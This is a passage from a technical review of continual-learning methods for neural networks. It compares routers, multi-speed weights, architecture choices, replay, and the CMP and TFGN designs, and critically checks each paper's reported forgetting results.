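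Theory also suggests that a router has to stop learning at some point. *Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) analyses linear experts and a router that assigns each incoming data set to one of them. It proves that after enough rounds the experts specialise, the router consistently chooses the right one, and forgetting settles at a small constant. This result requires the router's training to end once it has explored the experts. Adding experts lengthens that exploration and doesn't necessarily improve final performance.

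Their assumptions make the problem easier than strict sequential training. Tasks come at random from a fixed pool, so an old task can return many times while the router is still learning. Each data set also contains a distinctive signal that identifies its task, and the router assigns the whole set at once, which requires knowing which examples belong together. The router's loss has an added term that favours sending similar tasks to the same expert and another that balances the experts' workloads.

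Another solution is a router that training never changes. *APRIL* (Li and Tu, 2026) classifies recordings of breathing from different devices and years, and trains a separate LoRA expert for each group of recordings. A frozen audio network converts every recording to a list of features, and APRIL stores a few typical lists, or prototypes, for each group. For a new recording, it finds the two groups with the closest prototypes and chooses between their experts by combining the quality of the match with each expert's confidence.

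Average forgetting stayed below 1.0% on both data sets and in both task orders. Old experts never change, so an old recording can get a worse answer only if the program sends it to a newer expert. The method needs no labels at test time, but it needs a group label for each training recording, and the model grows by one expert per group. It has largely the same strengths and limits as the method with private parameters for each language task in the previous section.

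### Parts that learn at different speeds

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, a paper from Google, propose separating weights by how often they change. They replace a transformer's feed-forward layer with a chain of blocks, and every input passes through all of them. One block might update at every step and another only once in C steps, when it applies the accumulated changes:

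$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \sum_{t=1}^{C}\eta_t\,\nabla L(\theta; x_t)$$

The fast blocks adapt quickly to new material, and the slow ones are supposed to keep older knowledge that the fast ones have lost. In some versions, training at the slower level also sets the fast blocks' starting weights, so they can regain old knowledge when they reset.

This design does not make two tasks use different weights, so it does not reduce the overlap of their gradients. Updating a block less often does not necessarily reduce how far its weights move, either. Over a long phase of training, a block that applies the sum of 1,000 updates every 1,000 steps moves about as far as one that applies each update separately. The slow blocks retain more only if they have lower learning rates, which the formula allows, or if a task ends before they have updated much.

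Behrouz and colleagues adapted two Llama 3 models in this way, trained them on 15 billion more tokens and tested them on three class-incremental text-classification tasks with 70 to 150 classes. The adapted models, called Hope, were more accurate than EWC, than a method with an external classifier, and than an ordinary Llama model that had the same extra training and learned from examples in its prompt. The ordinary model's weights did not change during the test, so comparing it with Hope does not show whether several update speeds are better than one.

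A second experiment is more informative about the speeds. The models learned to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, first separately and then one after the other. The ordinary model's scores dropped sharply when it learned them in sequence. Hope did better with each additional level of memory, and with three it almost matched the ordinary model's scores from learning each language separately. These results support the design, but the sequence had only two languages, and neither experiment included replay.

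### Weights as a function of position

*Non-Interfering Weight Fields* (Chaudhry, 2026) combines routing with an idea from hypernetworks. It freezes the language model Mistral-7B and attaches 16 small LoRA adapters to each of the model's 224 weight matrices. A first pass through the model converts the input into a position, which is a list of 64 numbers. A small network called the weight field uses this position to score each adapter, and the eight highest-scoring adapters are active in a second pass, which produces the output. Different inputs can therefore use different combinations of adapters without a task label.

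When a task ends, the program runs its examples through the model again and records the region their positions occupy. It chooses 256 anchor points there and stores the field's output at each one. During later tasks, a "lock" term in the loss penalises any change in those outputs, and another term pushes the new task's positions away from the old region.

Chaudhry trained the model on general instructions and then on programming. The table shows its perplexity on general instructions, with four other methods for comparison.

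| Method | Before programming | After programming | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 3.85 | 7.14 | 85.5% |
| One LoRA adapter | 4.21 | 5.89 | 39.9% |
| EWC | 4.21 | 5.12 | 21.6% |
| Separate LoRA adapters, chosen by label | 4.21 | 4.21 | 0% |
| Weight field | 4.35 | 4.35 | 0% |

In Chaudhry's design, the protection against forgetting comes largely from a penalty called the lock term. When Chaudhry removed it and left the architecture unchanged, perplexity rose by 30.6%, which contradicts the paper's claim that the design makes forgetting "structurally impossible". Protection also came largely from a penalty in the hypernetwork experiments of 2019.

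The lock also leaves much of the model unprotected, because it preserves the scores that select the adapters but not the weights inside them. The field's output depends only on the position and the field's own weights, so training could rewrite every adapter and the lock term would still be zero. This contradicts Chaudhry's argument that the adapters can't change without changing the field's output. A hypernetwork's penalty doesn't have this gap because it covers all the generated weights. The component that computes positions isn't locked either, so an old input may get a different position and select different adapters.

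With two tasks, the adapters might avoid being overwritten anyway. Two random choices of 8 adapters from 16 share 4 on average (k²/n), but each task could also use a separate half of the bank, and Chaudhry reports that the two tasks used distinct subsets. A third task would then have to change adapters that the first two depend on. Chaudhry tested only two tasks, but one of the paper's charts shows zero forgetting as more tasks accumulate.

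The results call for further caution because the paper reports two different validation perplexities for general instructions after the first task, 2.49 in the text and 4.35 in the results table. The methods also had unequal capacity, since the adapter banks have 323 million trainable parameters, about 49 times as many as the LoRA models in the comparison.

### How the methods compare on the checklist

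The table applies the five conditions from the first section. "Yes" means that a method meets the condition.

| Method | No penalty term | No stored examples | No task identifier | No known boundaries | No growth | Also depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDMLP (Bricken and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | frozen image features, plain gradient descent |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning (Lin and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | frozen model, usage counts from background text |
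| SAME (Xie and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes | no | unclear | frozen model, statistics of old inputs, altered updates |
| APRIL (Li and Tu) | yes | yes | only at test time | no | no | frozen audio network, prototypes of old data |
| Hope (Behrouz and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes | depends on version | yes | pre-trained model, extra training before the test |
| Weight field (Chaudhry) | no | yes | yes | no | no | frozen model, stored anchor points |

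Hope's entry for boundaries varies because one version resets its fast blocks at the end of each context, which requires a signal that the context has ended. The weight field grows slightly because each task adds 256 anchor points and their stored outputs.

SDMLP and sparse memory fine-tuning meet all five conditions, and both rely on frozen layers beneath the part that learns. Those layers keep an input's code or query stable, but they also limit what the model can learn. If a new task needs features that the frozen layers don't compute, choosing different units or slots can't supply them. Lin and colleagues tested factual knowledge, for which a pre-trained language model probably already has suitable features. They list reasoning and coding among the tasks still to be tried.

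### A network where sharing was the solution

Structure can also prevent forgetting without keeping tasks apart. In *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer*, Ruiz-Garcia (2021) revisited McCloskey and Cohen's addition problem. Ruiz-Garcia suspected that their network had memorised individual answers, and that a network that could learn the rule for addition would treat sums with one and sums with two as examples of the same task.

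Ruiz-Garcia's network has 16 parameters. It receives numbers in binary and works through them one column at a time, from right to left, as in addition on paper. In each column, the two digits and the carry from the previous column form one of eight combinations. Each combination has two parameters, one for the digit to write down and one for the next carry. A sigmoid function turns each parameter into a value between 0 and 1, and training has to push that value towards whichever of the two is correct.

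The network trained for 2,000 steps on the "ones" and then 2,000 on the "twos". It did not forget the ones, and its loss on them kept falling throughout the second phase, so backward transfer was positive. Its loss on the twos had also fallen during the first phase, before it had trained on any of them. In a harder test, the network trained on one random sum at a time, for 50 steps each. At first its error on other sums rose because it was fitting each example separately. Later the error fell steadily in all 70 runs, although the slowest took about 5,000 steps to reach that stage.

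The two tasks share most of their weights here, so their gradients overlap heavily. The overlap helps because the value a parameter needs to have is the same for every sum that uses it, so the gradients tend to have a positive inner product.

The network meets all five conditions on the checklist, but Ruiz-Garcia built most of the solution into it before training began: the binary format, the order of the columns, the carry and the use of digits to select parameters. The network only had to fill in a table of 16 zeros and ones. Designers rarely know the rule behind a task this completely, and when they do, they might not need a neural network to learn it.

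Even then, the network learned only the entries that its examples used. None of the ones or twos has a column with two 1s and a carry, so the two parameters for that combination hardly changed. After both phases of training, the network still could not reliably add 3 and 3.

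## What happens when the approaches meet in the same experiment?

Ruiz-Garcia tailored a network to a single task. More ordinary design choices, such as width, depth and layer types, can also affect forgetting, sometimes more than an added remedy does. In *Architecture Matters in Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022) trained a wide range of image networks on the same sequences of tasks without any protection against forgetting. They then added elastic weight consolidation (EWC), A-GEM or replay to a few of them for comparison.

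Mirzadeh and colleagues' main benchmark split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes, with a separate output layer for each task. One of the networks they tested was ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer design. They removed only its global average pooling, the step just before the output layer that reduces each map of image features to its average. In the table, forgetting is the average drop in points from a task's best score. A-GEM and replay each stored 1,000 images.

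| Network | Training | Average accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | plain sequential | 45.0% | 36.8 |
| ResNet-18 | EWC | 50.6% | 26.6 |
| ResNet-18 | A-GEM | 61.8% | 22.9 |
| ResNet-18 | replay | 64.3% | 19.7 |
| ResNet-18 without global pooling | plain sequential | 67.4% | 11.2 |
| ResNet-18 without global pooling | A-GEM | 72.8% | 5.8 |
| ResNet-18 without global pooling | replay | 74.4% | 4.6 |
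| Small network with three convolutional layers | plain sequential | 68.1% | 8.7 |
| Small network with three convolutional layers | replay | 74.4% | 2.4 |

Removing the pooling step raised accuracy by 22 points, four times the gain from EWC and slightly more than the gain from replay. The modified network learned each new task about as well as the original (74.2% against 74.9%), so the improvement came from forgetting less. Adding replay to the modified network raised accuracy by another 7 points. The gains from a better architecture and a better training method can therefore be combined, and a comparison of methods on one poorly chosen network may not predict how they would rank on another.

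### Why the last layer matters

When Mirzadeh and colleagues added global pooling to the small network, its output layer received 512 numbers instead of 8,192, and forgetting rose from 8.7 to 14.3 points. They attribute the increase to the narrower output layer. To test this, they gave the last convolutional layer 16 times as many channels, so that 8,192 numbers remained after pooling, and forgetting fell to 5.2 points. But that network had 32.3 million parameters instead of 1.5 million, so its size may also have helped.

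Some of the apparent benefit of a wider network may instead come from the separate output layers. Training on later tasks never updates their weights, and the task label selects which layer to use at test time. Each layer has five classes, so it has 40,960 weights if it receives 8,192 numbers, as it does without pooling, and 2,560 if it receives 512, as it does with pooling. These reserved weights make up about a third of the small network's parameters without pooling and about 3% with it.

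Pooling had the opposite effect when the small network trained on all the data together, raising its accuracy from 73.4% to 76.9%. A design chosen for its results in ordinary training can therefore be a worse choice for sequential training.

The gain was smaller on ImageNet, which Mirzadeh and colleagues split into ten tasks of 100 classes. They replaced global pooling in a 34-layer network with a milder form that averages over small patches. Forgetting fell from 17.3 or 19.0 points (two tables in the paper differ) to 4.2, but the network's accuracy on new tasks also fell by 8 to 10 points. Average accuracy rose only 3.3 points, from 62.7% to 66.0%.

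### Width, depth and normalisation

Wider networks forgot less. Multiplying the number of channels in the smallest convolutional network by 16 cut forgetting on CIFAR-100 from 12.6 to 4.7 points, but it also increased the number of parameters from 0.3 million to 26.9 million. Going from three to six convolutional layers, by contrast, raised forgetting from 8.7 to 12.4 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that in wide networks, activity is sparser and the gradients of different tasks are closer to orthogonal, which would reduce the overlap that causes forgetting.

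Width made less difference on five sequential rotated-digit tasks, where all tasks shared one output layer and the network received no task label. Forgetting was 31.5 points in a two-layer network with 128 units per layer and 29.6 points in one with 512. This would be expected if reserved output weights account for part of the effect on CIFAR-100, though the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

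A wide network can also forget less because it has learned less. *Rethinking the Stability-Plasticity Trade-off in Continual Learning from an Architectural Perspective* (2025) compared three networks on Split MNIST, each with about 1.9 million parameters. The widest and shallowest reached 79% accuracy on new tasks and forgot 27 points, while the narrowest and deepest reached 87% and forgot 59. The wide network was more stable even relative to what it had learned, losing about a third of it while the deep one lost about two thirds, but it learned new tasks less well.

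*Grow-Prune-Freeze Networks* (2026), however, trained networks to navigate by smell and found that deeper ones did better than wider ones in nearly every experiment. The paper attributes this to the small amount of training data and predicts that wider networks would outperform deeper ones with more data.

Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity using averages over the current batch, can help or hurt depending on the tasks. On CIFAR-100, it raised the small network's accuracy from 68.1% to 74.0%, mostly by improving learning. On Permuted MNIST, it raised forgetting from 10.9 to 32.5 points and lowered accuracy from 86.8% to 73.2%. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that the averages stayed nearly constant across the CIFAR-100 tasks but changed with each scrambling of the pixels in Permuted MNIST, so images from earlier tasks pass through a layer that has adjusted to different inputs.

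Other components mattered less. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, improved learning about as much as batch normalisation did. Skip connections, which let signals bypass layers, made almost no difference.

None of these designs stops forgetting, and longer training makes it worse. When Mirzadeh and colleagues trained for 50 passes over each task instead of 10, forgetting rose from 11.2 to 17.3 points in ResNet-18 without global pooling, and from 8.7 to 14.4 points in the small network.

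### Letting the network grow between tasks

Hahn and Raghavan (2026), in *The Effect of Architecture During Continual Learning*, argue that training the weights of a fixed network can't keep up with a long series of changing tasks, so the architecture has to change too. At each new task, their method tries out wider layers and keeps the best size it finds. It then converts each old weight matrix W to the new size:

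$$V = A\,W B^\top$$

During this step, training adjusts A and B while W stays frozen. The shapes of A and B determine V's new dimensions. Ordinary training then continues from V.

The experiment had four conditions. Two used a fixed network, with and without refinements to the training schedule. A third searched for a new network size at each task but started the resized network from random weights. The fourth was the full method. All four replayed stored examples, so the experiment can't show what a changing architecture would achieve without old data.

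On ten regression tasks, each a different sine curve, the fixed network's average squared error was 0.0256. Changing the network's size through architecture search, but with random weights, barely reduced the error, to 0.0251. The full method, which also transferred the old weights, reduced it to 0.0156.

Hahn and Raghavan also report 37% less forgetting, measured from each task's lowest error. But backward transfer (BWT), measured in squared error with positive values meaning improvement, was +0.0014 for the fixed network and +0.0005 for the full method. By that measure, the full method retained old tasks no better than the fixed network did, and outperformed it because it learned each task better.

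The same pattern is clearer in a test on ten artificial-graph classification tasks. The full method averaged 89.3% and the fixed network 79.4%, but the full method forgot 3.6 points on average, compared with 0.5 for the fixed network. On ten digit tasks, the full method did better for the first three, then deteriorated sharply at a task that rotated and sheared the images by 92 degrees. Training A and B for longer reduced the damage.

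The search works mainly by adding units, so the full method tends to end with a larger network than the one it is compared with. Training a fixed network of that final size from the start would show whether any advantage comes from changing the architecture during training or only from having more units.

### Replay, distillation and masking on the same tasks

In *A Comparative Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation in Sequential Task Adaptation*, Abrahamyan and Kumar (2026) compared three kinds of remedy on CLINC150, a data set of short text requests to a digital assistant, each labelled with one of 150 intents. They divided the intents into ten tasks and trained a simple feed-forward network, a gated recurrent unit (GRU, which reads a sentence one token at a time) and a small transformer.

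The replay method was maximally interfered retrieval (MIR). For each batch of new data, it tries out a training step, finds the stored examples whose loss would rise most, and adds those to the batch. The distillation method was learning without forgetting, which is meant to preserve the network's old outputs. The masking method was hard attention to the task (HAT). The table gives final average accuracy over the ten tasks.

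| Training | Feed-forward | GRU | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 87.7% | 84.5% | 87.1% |
| Plain sequential | 10.0% | 9.2% | 10.2% |
| Replay | 19.3% | 58.5% | 74.4% |
| Distillation | 0.7% | 18.9% | 52.5% |
| Masking | 41.3% | 9.4% | 13.0% |
| Distillation and masking | 5.0% | 21.6% | 32.4% |
| Replay and distillation | 2.5% | 73.2% | 75.3% |
| Replay and masking | 97.4% | 87.6% | 87.3% |
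| All three | 84.8% | 90.6% | 87.1% |

Replay was the most reliable single method, although masking beat it on the feed-forward network. No method without stored examples scored above 52.5% on any network. Networks trained with replay alone still forgot a good deal, with a backward transfer (BWT) of −16 points on the transformer and −77 on the feed-forward network.

HAT's masks are supposed to make forgetting almost impossible, so its failure on the GRU and the transformer is surprising. On the GRU, its BWT was −96 points, which means the network learned the tasks well and then forgot nearly all of them. A likely reason is that all 150 intents shared one output layer. This would fit the single numbering of intents across tasks and the score of about 10% for plain sequential training, which is what a network would get by recognising only the last task's intents. The original HAT experiments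 gave each task its own output layer. With a shared one, the masks could have preserved the activity inside the network while later tasks still lowered the scores of old intents. Replay would correct those scores, which could explain why replay and masking work so well together.

The 97.4% in the feed-forward column also needs care because it is almost 10 points above joint training. Abrahamyan and Kumar suggest that continual learning methods act as regularisers, helping the network generalise. But HAT needs a task identifier to select its mask. If the program used task identifiers to choose masks for the test sentences, the masked network had a strong hint about which group of intents to choose from that the jointly trained network lacked. A joint model with the same masks would be a fairer reference.

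The study uses one data set and one task order, and Abrahamyan and Kumar did not test whether the differences hold across random seeds. They also left out EWC and gradient projection memory (GPM), so the results can't be combined with the earlier comparison of those two methods.

### Why replay is hard to beat, and what it costs

Replay adds the missing term to the loss. Suppose a share α of each batch comes from old task A and the rest from new task B. To first order, a training step of size η then changes A's loss by

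$$-\eta\left[(1-\alpha)\,g_A\cdot g_B + \alpha\,\lVert g_A\rVert^2\right]$$

The first part is the interference described earlier, which can raise A's loss. The second part comes from replay and always lowers A's loss, by more when A's gradient is larger. Right after the network has learned A, that gradient is near zero, so replay has almost no effect. Once training on B starts to damage performance on A, A's gradient grows and replay counteracts the damage.

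In the two-weight model, mixed training solves both tasks for any α between 0 and 1, while diagonal EWC reached only a compromise between them. EWC roughly approximates task A's loss, whereas replay measures the loss itself on stored examples. A small or unrepresentative sample weakens this advantage, as the BWT figures for replay in the intent experiment suggest.

For language models, the main drawback is the extra computation. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models of 99 million to six billion parameters on English, French and German in turn, with 100 billion tokens of each, and extended the sequence to Arabic and Japanese. It set α to 0, 25% or 50%. To train on the same amount of new text, a model must process 1/(1 − α) times as many tokens, which is a third more at 25% and twice as many at 50%.

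Each increase in replay made learning more stable, but with diminishing returns. Replaying 25% was a better use of computation than training a larger model, but training a larger model was a better use than raising replay to 50%.

The paper also combined replay with a simple way of aligning gradients. Every 500 batches, the model goes back to its earlier weights and moves only a tenth of the way towards the new ones:

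$$\theta \leftarrow \theta_{\text{old}} + 0.1\,(\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}})$$

In theory, this favours weights at which different batches have gradients with positive inner products, so that learning from one helps with the others. It needs almost no extra computation and led to more stable learning.

Storage was not a serious obstacle. The old text stayed on disk, and a background process loaded it as needed. At four bytes per token, 100 billion tokens take up 400 gigabytes, which is little for anyone who can afford to train on that much text. A developer who still has the old data but trains without it therefore saves about a quarter of the computation at the lower replay rate, but gives up the most dependable protection available. Training without the old data makes more sense when it is confidential, or when another company trained the original model and never released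 its text.

This study doesn't test architecture against replay, because it left out modular designs such as mixtures of experts. Its stated reasons were that others had studied these designs and that their benefits are largely unrelated to those of replay.

### CMP: a sparse network without replay or labels

CMP (Cognitive Memory Primitive), the architecture whose scores appeared in the discussion of BWT, takes the opposite approach. Atmuri and Bhogarajula designed it to learn one kind of text after another without storing training text, receiving a task identifier or passing errors back through the network. It predicts the next byte of text in five stages.

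1. **Sparse code.** Two fixed random tables turn the previous byte and the current one into lists of 1,024 numbers. CMP multiplies the lists entry by entry and sets all but the 64 largest results to zero.
2. **Memory.** A short-term store has 64 slots for earlier codes and a long-term store has 256. The current code retrieves a weighted average of the slots most similar to it. It can change a slot only if the match is close enough.
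3. **Coarser code.** Another fixed step combines two successive codes into one that covers a slightly longer stretch of text.
4. **Prediction error.** A trained matrix predicts the sparse code from the coarser one, and the difference becomes a further signal.
5. **Output.** A linear layer adds up all these signals, together with running averages of earlier context, to give a score for each of the 256 possible next bytes.

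The output weights learn by a local rule. If φ is one of the signals, p the predicted probabilities and y the correct answer (1 for the right byte and 0 for the others), the update for a single position is

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(y - p)\,\phi^\top$$

For a linear output layer, this learning rule is exactly a step of gradient descent on the ordinary prediction loss, although an earlier version of the paper, which Atmuri and Bhogarajula wrote with Akshay Kumar, calls it "gradient-free". Unlike a normal network, CMP does not propagate the error past that layer. The tables and the coarser code never change, and the matrix that predicts the sparse code has a separate objective.

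The last component is a throttle on the output layer. After each domain, CMP measures how far every output matrix moved on average and adds this to a running total I. It then scales down later updates to that matrix:

$$I \leftarrow I + \text{mean}\,\lvert W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}\rvert, \qquad \Delta W \leftarrow \frac{\Delta W}{1+\lambda I}$$

With λ at 5, as in the experiments, a matrix that moved by an average of 0.1 in each domain would learn at two thirds of its original speed after one domain and at one sixth after ten.

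### The result, and how far it reaches

Atmuri and Bhogarajula compared CMP with a transformer of the same size, about 6.5 million parameters, using the same 3.8 million bytes of text. BWT is in bits per byte here, and positive values mean forgetting. The transformer's BWT was +2.790 with plain sequential training and +2.246 with online EWC. CMP's was +0.148, about a fifteenth of the transformer's with online EWC.

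This comparison covered fewer domains than the paper's headline experiment. The earlier version's abstract links the result to a sequence of 15 domains, but its chart of this comparison is labeled "5 domains". The later version omits the label. The 15-domain experiment, in which CMP's BWT averaged +0.241 over three seeds, used much less text and did not include a transformer for comparison.

CMP also predicts text much worse than a transformer. On a single domain it needs 3.1 to 3.3 bits per byte, and in the 15-domain experiment it beat a simple table of byte pairs by 0.41 to 1.22 bits. An average loss of 0.24 bits is a substantial part of that margin.

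CMP's weak starting performance doesn't explain the whole result, however. If CMP started from 3.1 to 3.3 bits in the comparison too, it finished at about 3.3 to 3.4 on its old domains. To finish lower than that, the transformer with EWC would have had to start at about 1.2 bits or less, which is unlikely for such a small model. CMP therefore probably predicted the old text better at the end, while the transformer was better on the text it had just learned. The full results matrices for both models would settle this.

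The choice of competing methods also helped CMP. EWC reduced the transformer's forgetting by only a fifth, but Atmuri and Bhogarajula describe no search for a suitable penalty strength, and the best value can differ by orders of magnitude between set-ups. They did not include replay among the methods they compared. The results for different task orders, +0.24 to +0.44, came from the smaller amount of text, so it is unfair to compare them directly with the transformer's scores, as the paper does.

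On Split MNIST, CMP showed no advantage. BWT was −0.0207 bits per byte with the sparse, throttled version and −0.0211 with the dense baseline, a difference within the variation between seeds. Neither version forgot anything by this measure, so there was no forgetting for the throttle to prevent. The result therefore doesn't support the method, but it isn't strong evidence against it either.

Increasing the model's size to 29.8 million parameters improved BWT only from +0.148 to +0.140. Attempts to make CMP more accurate have also failed so far. An earlier design with four stacked layers reached about 2.5 bits per byte on a single domain, but Atmuri and Bhogarajula never tested it for forgetting. When they built those layers into CMP, its score worsened from 3.27 to 3.48. They suspect that the new layers' dense activity disrupted a memory designed for sparse codes.

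### Which part of CMP prevents forgetting?

The earlier version of the paper attributes forgetting to backpropagation, the standard method of passing errors back through a network. The later version drops that claim and says only that the combination of parts works. The cause is still unclear, because CMP and the transformer differ in almost everything: the sparse code, the memory, the learning rule, the number of layers that learn and the throttle.

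The sparse code can't keep the domains apart by itself. It depends only on the last two bytes, so the letters "th" activate the same 64 units in Shakespeare and in a Python comment. If the next letter tends to differ between the two, training on one will disturb predictions for the other. The code limits this damage by keeping different byte pairs apart.

The throttle may account for much of CMP's reduction in forgetting. It adds nothing to the loss, so CMP formally meets the checklist's first condition, but like EWC, it is meant to make parameters that mattered earlier harder to change. It is cruder than EWC because it slows a whole matrix at once and doesn't pull the weights back towards their old values. In effect, it is a learning rate that falls after every domain. The 2020 study of training regimes had already found that settings including a decaying learning rate greatly reduced forgetting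 in an ordinary network.

It also fails the fourth condition, because it needs a signal that a domain has ended to measure how far the weights have moved. Measuring the movement every few thousand steps instead might avoid this, but Atmuri and Bhogarajula did not try it. The second condition is a borderline case, because the long-term memory holds no training examples but can carry codes from old text into later phases.

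Two simple experiments would show how much the throttle contributes. The first would run CMP on the text domains without it, which the paper does not report, and the second would apply the same throttle to the transformer. EWC could also protect CMP's output layer, because that layer has an ordinary gradient, and this would compare the two rules on the same network.

The most useful control would keep only the fixed random codes and the linear output layer, and remove the memory, the prediction error and the throttle. This model could still forget, as the two-weight example did with a single linear layer. But its internal features couldn't drift, whereas every layer of the transformer can change. If the control's BWT stayed close to +0.15, freezing most of the network would be enough to explain CMP's result, and would also help explain why CMP predicts text so poorly. If the control's BWT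 rose well above that, adding the removed parts back one at a time would show which of them protects the old domains.

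## Does architectural protection hold in a large language model?

CMP has between 6 and 30 million parameters. Ganguli makes the same kind of claim, more directly than anyone else, for language models with up to nine billion parameters. TFGN's structure alone is supposed to prevent forgetting. The reported backward transfer (BWT) is close to zero in every run. However, the perplexity tables behind those figures show that TFGN usually learned much less than the comparison models, so it had less to forget.

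This section uses Ganguli's version of BWT, which is the relative change in perplexity with its sign reversed. A value of −0.10 means that perplexity on earlier domains rose by 10% on average.

### What Ganguli discloses

TFGN adds a component, which Ganguli calls an overlay, inside each block of a transformer. The overlay can be built into a new model with random weights (the "from-scratch" runs) or added to a pre-trained model (the "retrofit" runs). In both cases, the whole model first trains on English prose. Most of the weights are then frozen, and later phases train only part of the overlay. Adding the overlay to Llama 3.1 8B brings the total to about nine billion parameters, of which about 470 million stay trainable after the first phase.

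Ganguli describes the principle as shared reading with separated writing. The model uses every weight to process every token, so whatever it learns from Python is available when it reads JavaScript. Updates from different kinds of text are supposed to fall in nearly separate subspaces of the trainable weights, with the subspace determined only by the text's content.

Gradient projection achieves both of these properties by altering each update so that outputs for old inputs stay the same. TFGN would have to achieve something close to that through structure alone, but Ganguli withholds the mechanism, code, trained weights and hyperparameters, and offers access only under a non-disclosure agreement while seeking a patent. Ganguli concedes that the paper's claims are "not falsifiable from the public paper alone".

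A setting called "ER" is also unexplained, except that the appendix expands the abbreviation as "enhanced routing". ER was on in every from-scratch run and off in every retrofit run, so a difference between the two can't be attributed to pre-training alone.

According to Ganguli, TFGN uses no penalty term, stored examples or task identifier, so it meets the first three conditions on the checklist. It doesn't fully meet the fourth, because someone has to decide when the first phase ends and freezing begins. It meets the fifth, since the overlay has a fixed size, but the comparison models were smaller. With GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from OpenAI, TFGN had 739 million parameters in total, compared with 355 million for the fine-tuned model and 393 million for the from-scratch LoRA model.

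### Six kinds of text, one after another

The GPT-2 models were trained on all six domains, with a billion tokens of each. In the from-scratch runs, BWT was −0.083 for TFGN, −1.170 for ordinary fine-tuning and −1.005 for a LoRA adapter of rank 256. Perplexity on the earlier domains therefore rose by 8% with TFGN and roughly doubled with the other two methods. The table shows perplexity on each domain just after the model learned it and at the end of the sequence.

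| Text, in training order | TFGN | Fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 31.2 → 31.4 | 33.8 → 67.4 | 33.8 → 59.2 |
| Python | 10.8 → 11.8 | 2.8 → 4.3 | 3.8 → 6.1 |
| Mathematics | 41.1 → 41.2 | 14.8 → 31.0 | 21.4 → 42.7 |
| Biomedical | 30.8 → 30.8 | 11.8 → 43.3 | 17.6 → 49.5 |
| Chinese | 18.4 → 18.4 | 4.7 → 7.3 | 6.5 → 12.1 |
| JavaScript | 12.1 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

The prose row is the best evidence for TFGN. The model had learned prose at least as well as the others, and it kept that ability through five more phases and five billion tokens. Freezing most of the weights can't fully explain this, because the LoRA model's original weights were frozen too and its perplexity on prose still rose from 33.8 to 59.2.

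TFGN's results in the other rows are less impressive. The fine-tuned model forgot much of its Python but still ended with a perplexity of 4.3, compared with 11.8 for TFGN. At the end of the sequence, the fine-tuned model had lower perplexity on four of the six domains, and TFGN had lower perplexity on prose and biomedical text. The equally weighted geometric mean of the six final perplexities is about 14 for fine-tuning, 18 for LoRA and 22 for TFGN.

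TFGN learned almost nothing in two of its training phases. A billion tokens of mathematics lowered its perplexity on mathematics from 41.2 to 41.1, and a billion tokens of biomedical text lowered its perplexity on biomedical text from 31.5 to 30.8. In the same phases, the fine-tuned model's perplexity fell from 36.1 to 14.8 on mathematics and from 29.0 to 11.8 on biomedical text. Ganguli credits the mathematics phase with a 17% improvement, but measures it from the end of the prose phase, and nearly all of it came from the Python training in between. TFGN therefore had almost nothing new to forget in two of the five domains included in its average.

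The published figures are also inconsistent. According to the text, perplexity on Chinese rose from 18.4 to 22.0 during the JavaScript phase, which would be TFGN's largest loss, but the table gives 18.4 for both values. The five per-domain values printed under the table average −0.052, not −0.083. The other two six-domain TFGN runs have similar mismatches. These mismatches don't close the gap to −1.170, but they make the exact ratios, such as "14 times" less forgetting, unreliable.

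Ganguli also reports forward transfer, which is a strength of the design. Perplexity on JavaScript had fallen by 62% before the model trained on any JavaScript, mostly because of the Python phase. This supports the claim that what the model learns in one domain helps it in others. Ganguli doesn't calculate the same figure for the comparison models, but the results tables for those models give 76% for fine-tuning and 48% for LoRA. TFGN therefore kept this benefit through three unrelated phases better than LoRA did, but not as well as fine-tuning.

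### Does the model still write English?

Ganguli also collected samples of what the models wrote, including the Llama model's Python continuation described earlier. When given that opening about the history of artificial intelligence after the Python phase, all three comparison models with published samples drifted into code or software licences, while all five TFGN models continued it in English. After the Chinese phase, the two from-scratch GPT-2 comparison models switched to Chinese partway through the same English sentence, but the three TFGN models didn't.

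This is a useful test of stability, but a model that has learned little Python will also continue an English sentence in English. The Chinese samples show the difference between stability and learning. Given the opening of a sentence about ancient Chinese literature, the fine-tuned model wrote readable but not very relevant Chinese. The TFGN models produced strings of characters that mostly don't form words or sentences. Ganguli counts the TFGN outputs as successes, noting "partial coherence".

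There is also some evidence from HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most plausible ending for a short passage. In the GPT-2 Medium retrofit runs, TFGN fell from 40.6% to 39.8% over the six phases, while the fine-tuned model fell from 41.8% to 36.2%. LoRA ended at 38.2%. With only 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about two points, so TFGN's lead over LoRA may be chance, but its lead over fine-tuning is more convincing.

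### Nine billion parameters, starting from random weights

The runs with Llama 3.1 8B stopped after three domains because of the cost. Only one pair started from the same point, with random weights on both sides. TFGN's BWT was −0.095 and the fine-tuned model's was −0.374, so by this measure TFGN forgot about a quarter as much. These are the perplexities behind the two numbers:

| Text | Model | After prose | After Python | After mathematics |
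|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | TFGN | 34.9 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| Prose | fine-tuning | 33.2 | 50.4 | 36.8 |
| Python | TFGN | 1,753 | 808 | 962 |
| Python | fine-tuning | 1,339 | 7.90 | 12.97 |
| Mathematics | TFGN | 122 | 119 | 89.5 |
| Mathematics | fine-tuning | 124 | 45.4 | 19.4 |

After a billion tokens of Python, TFGN still had a perplexity of 808, so it had barely learned the language. The fine-tuned model reached 7.90 with half as much text. Training on mathematics then raised perplexity on Python by 19% for TFGN and 64% for the fine-tuned model. BWT measures only those percentages, so by that metric the fine-tuned model forgot more, even though it was still far better at Python, with a perplexity of 12.97 compared with TFGN's 962.

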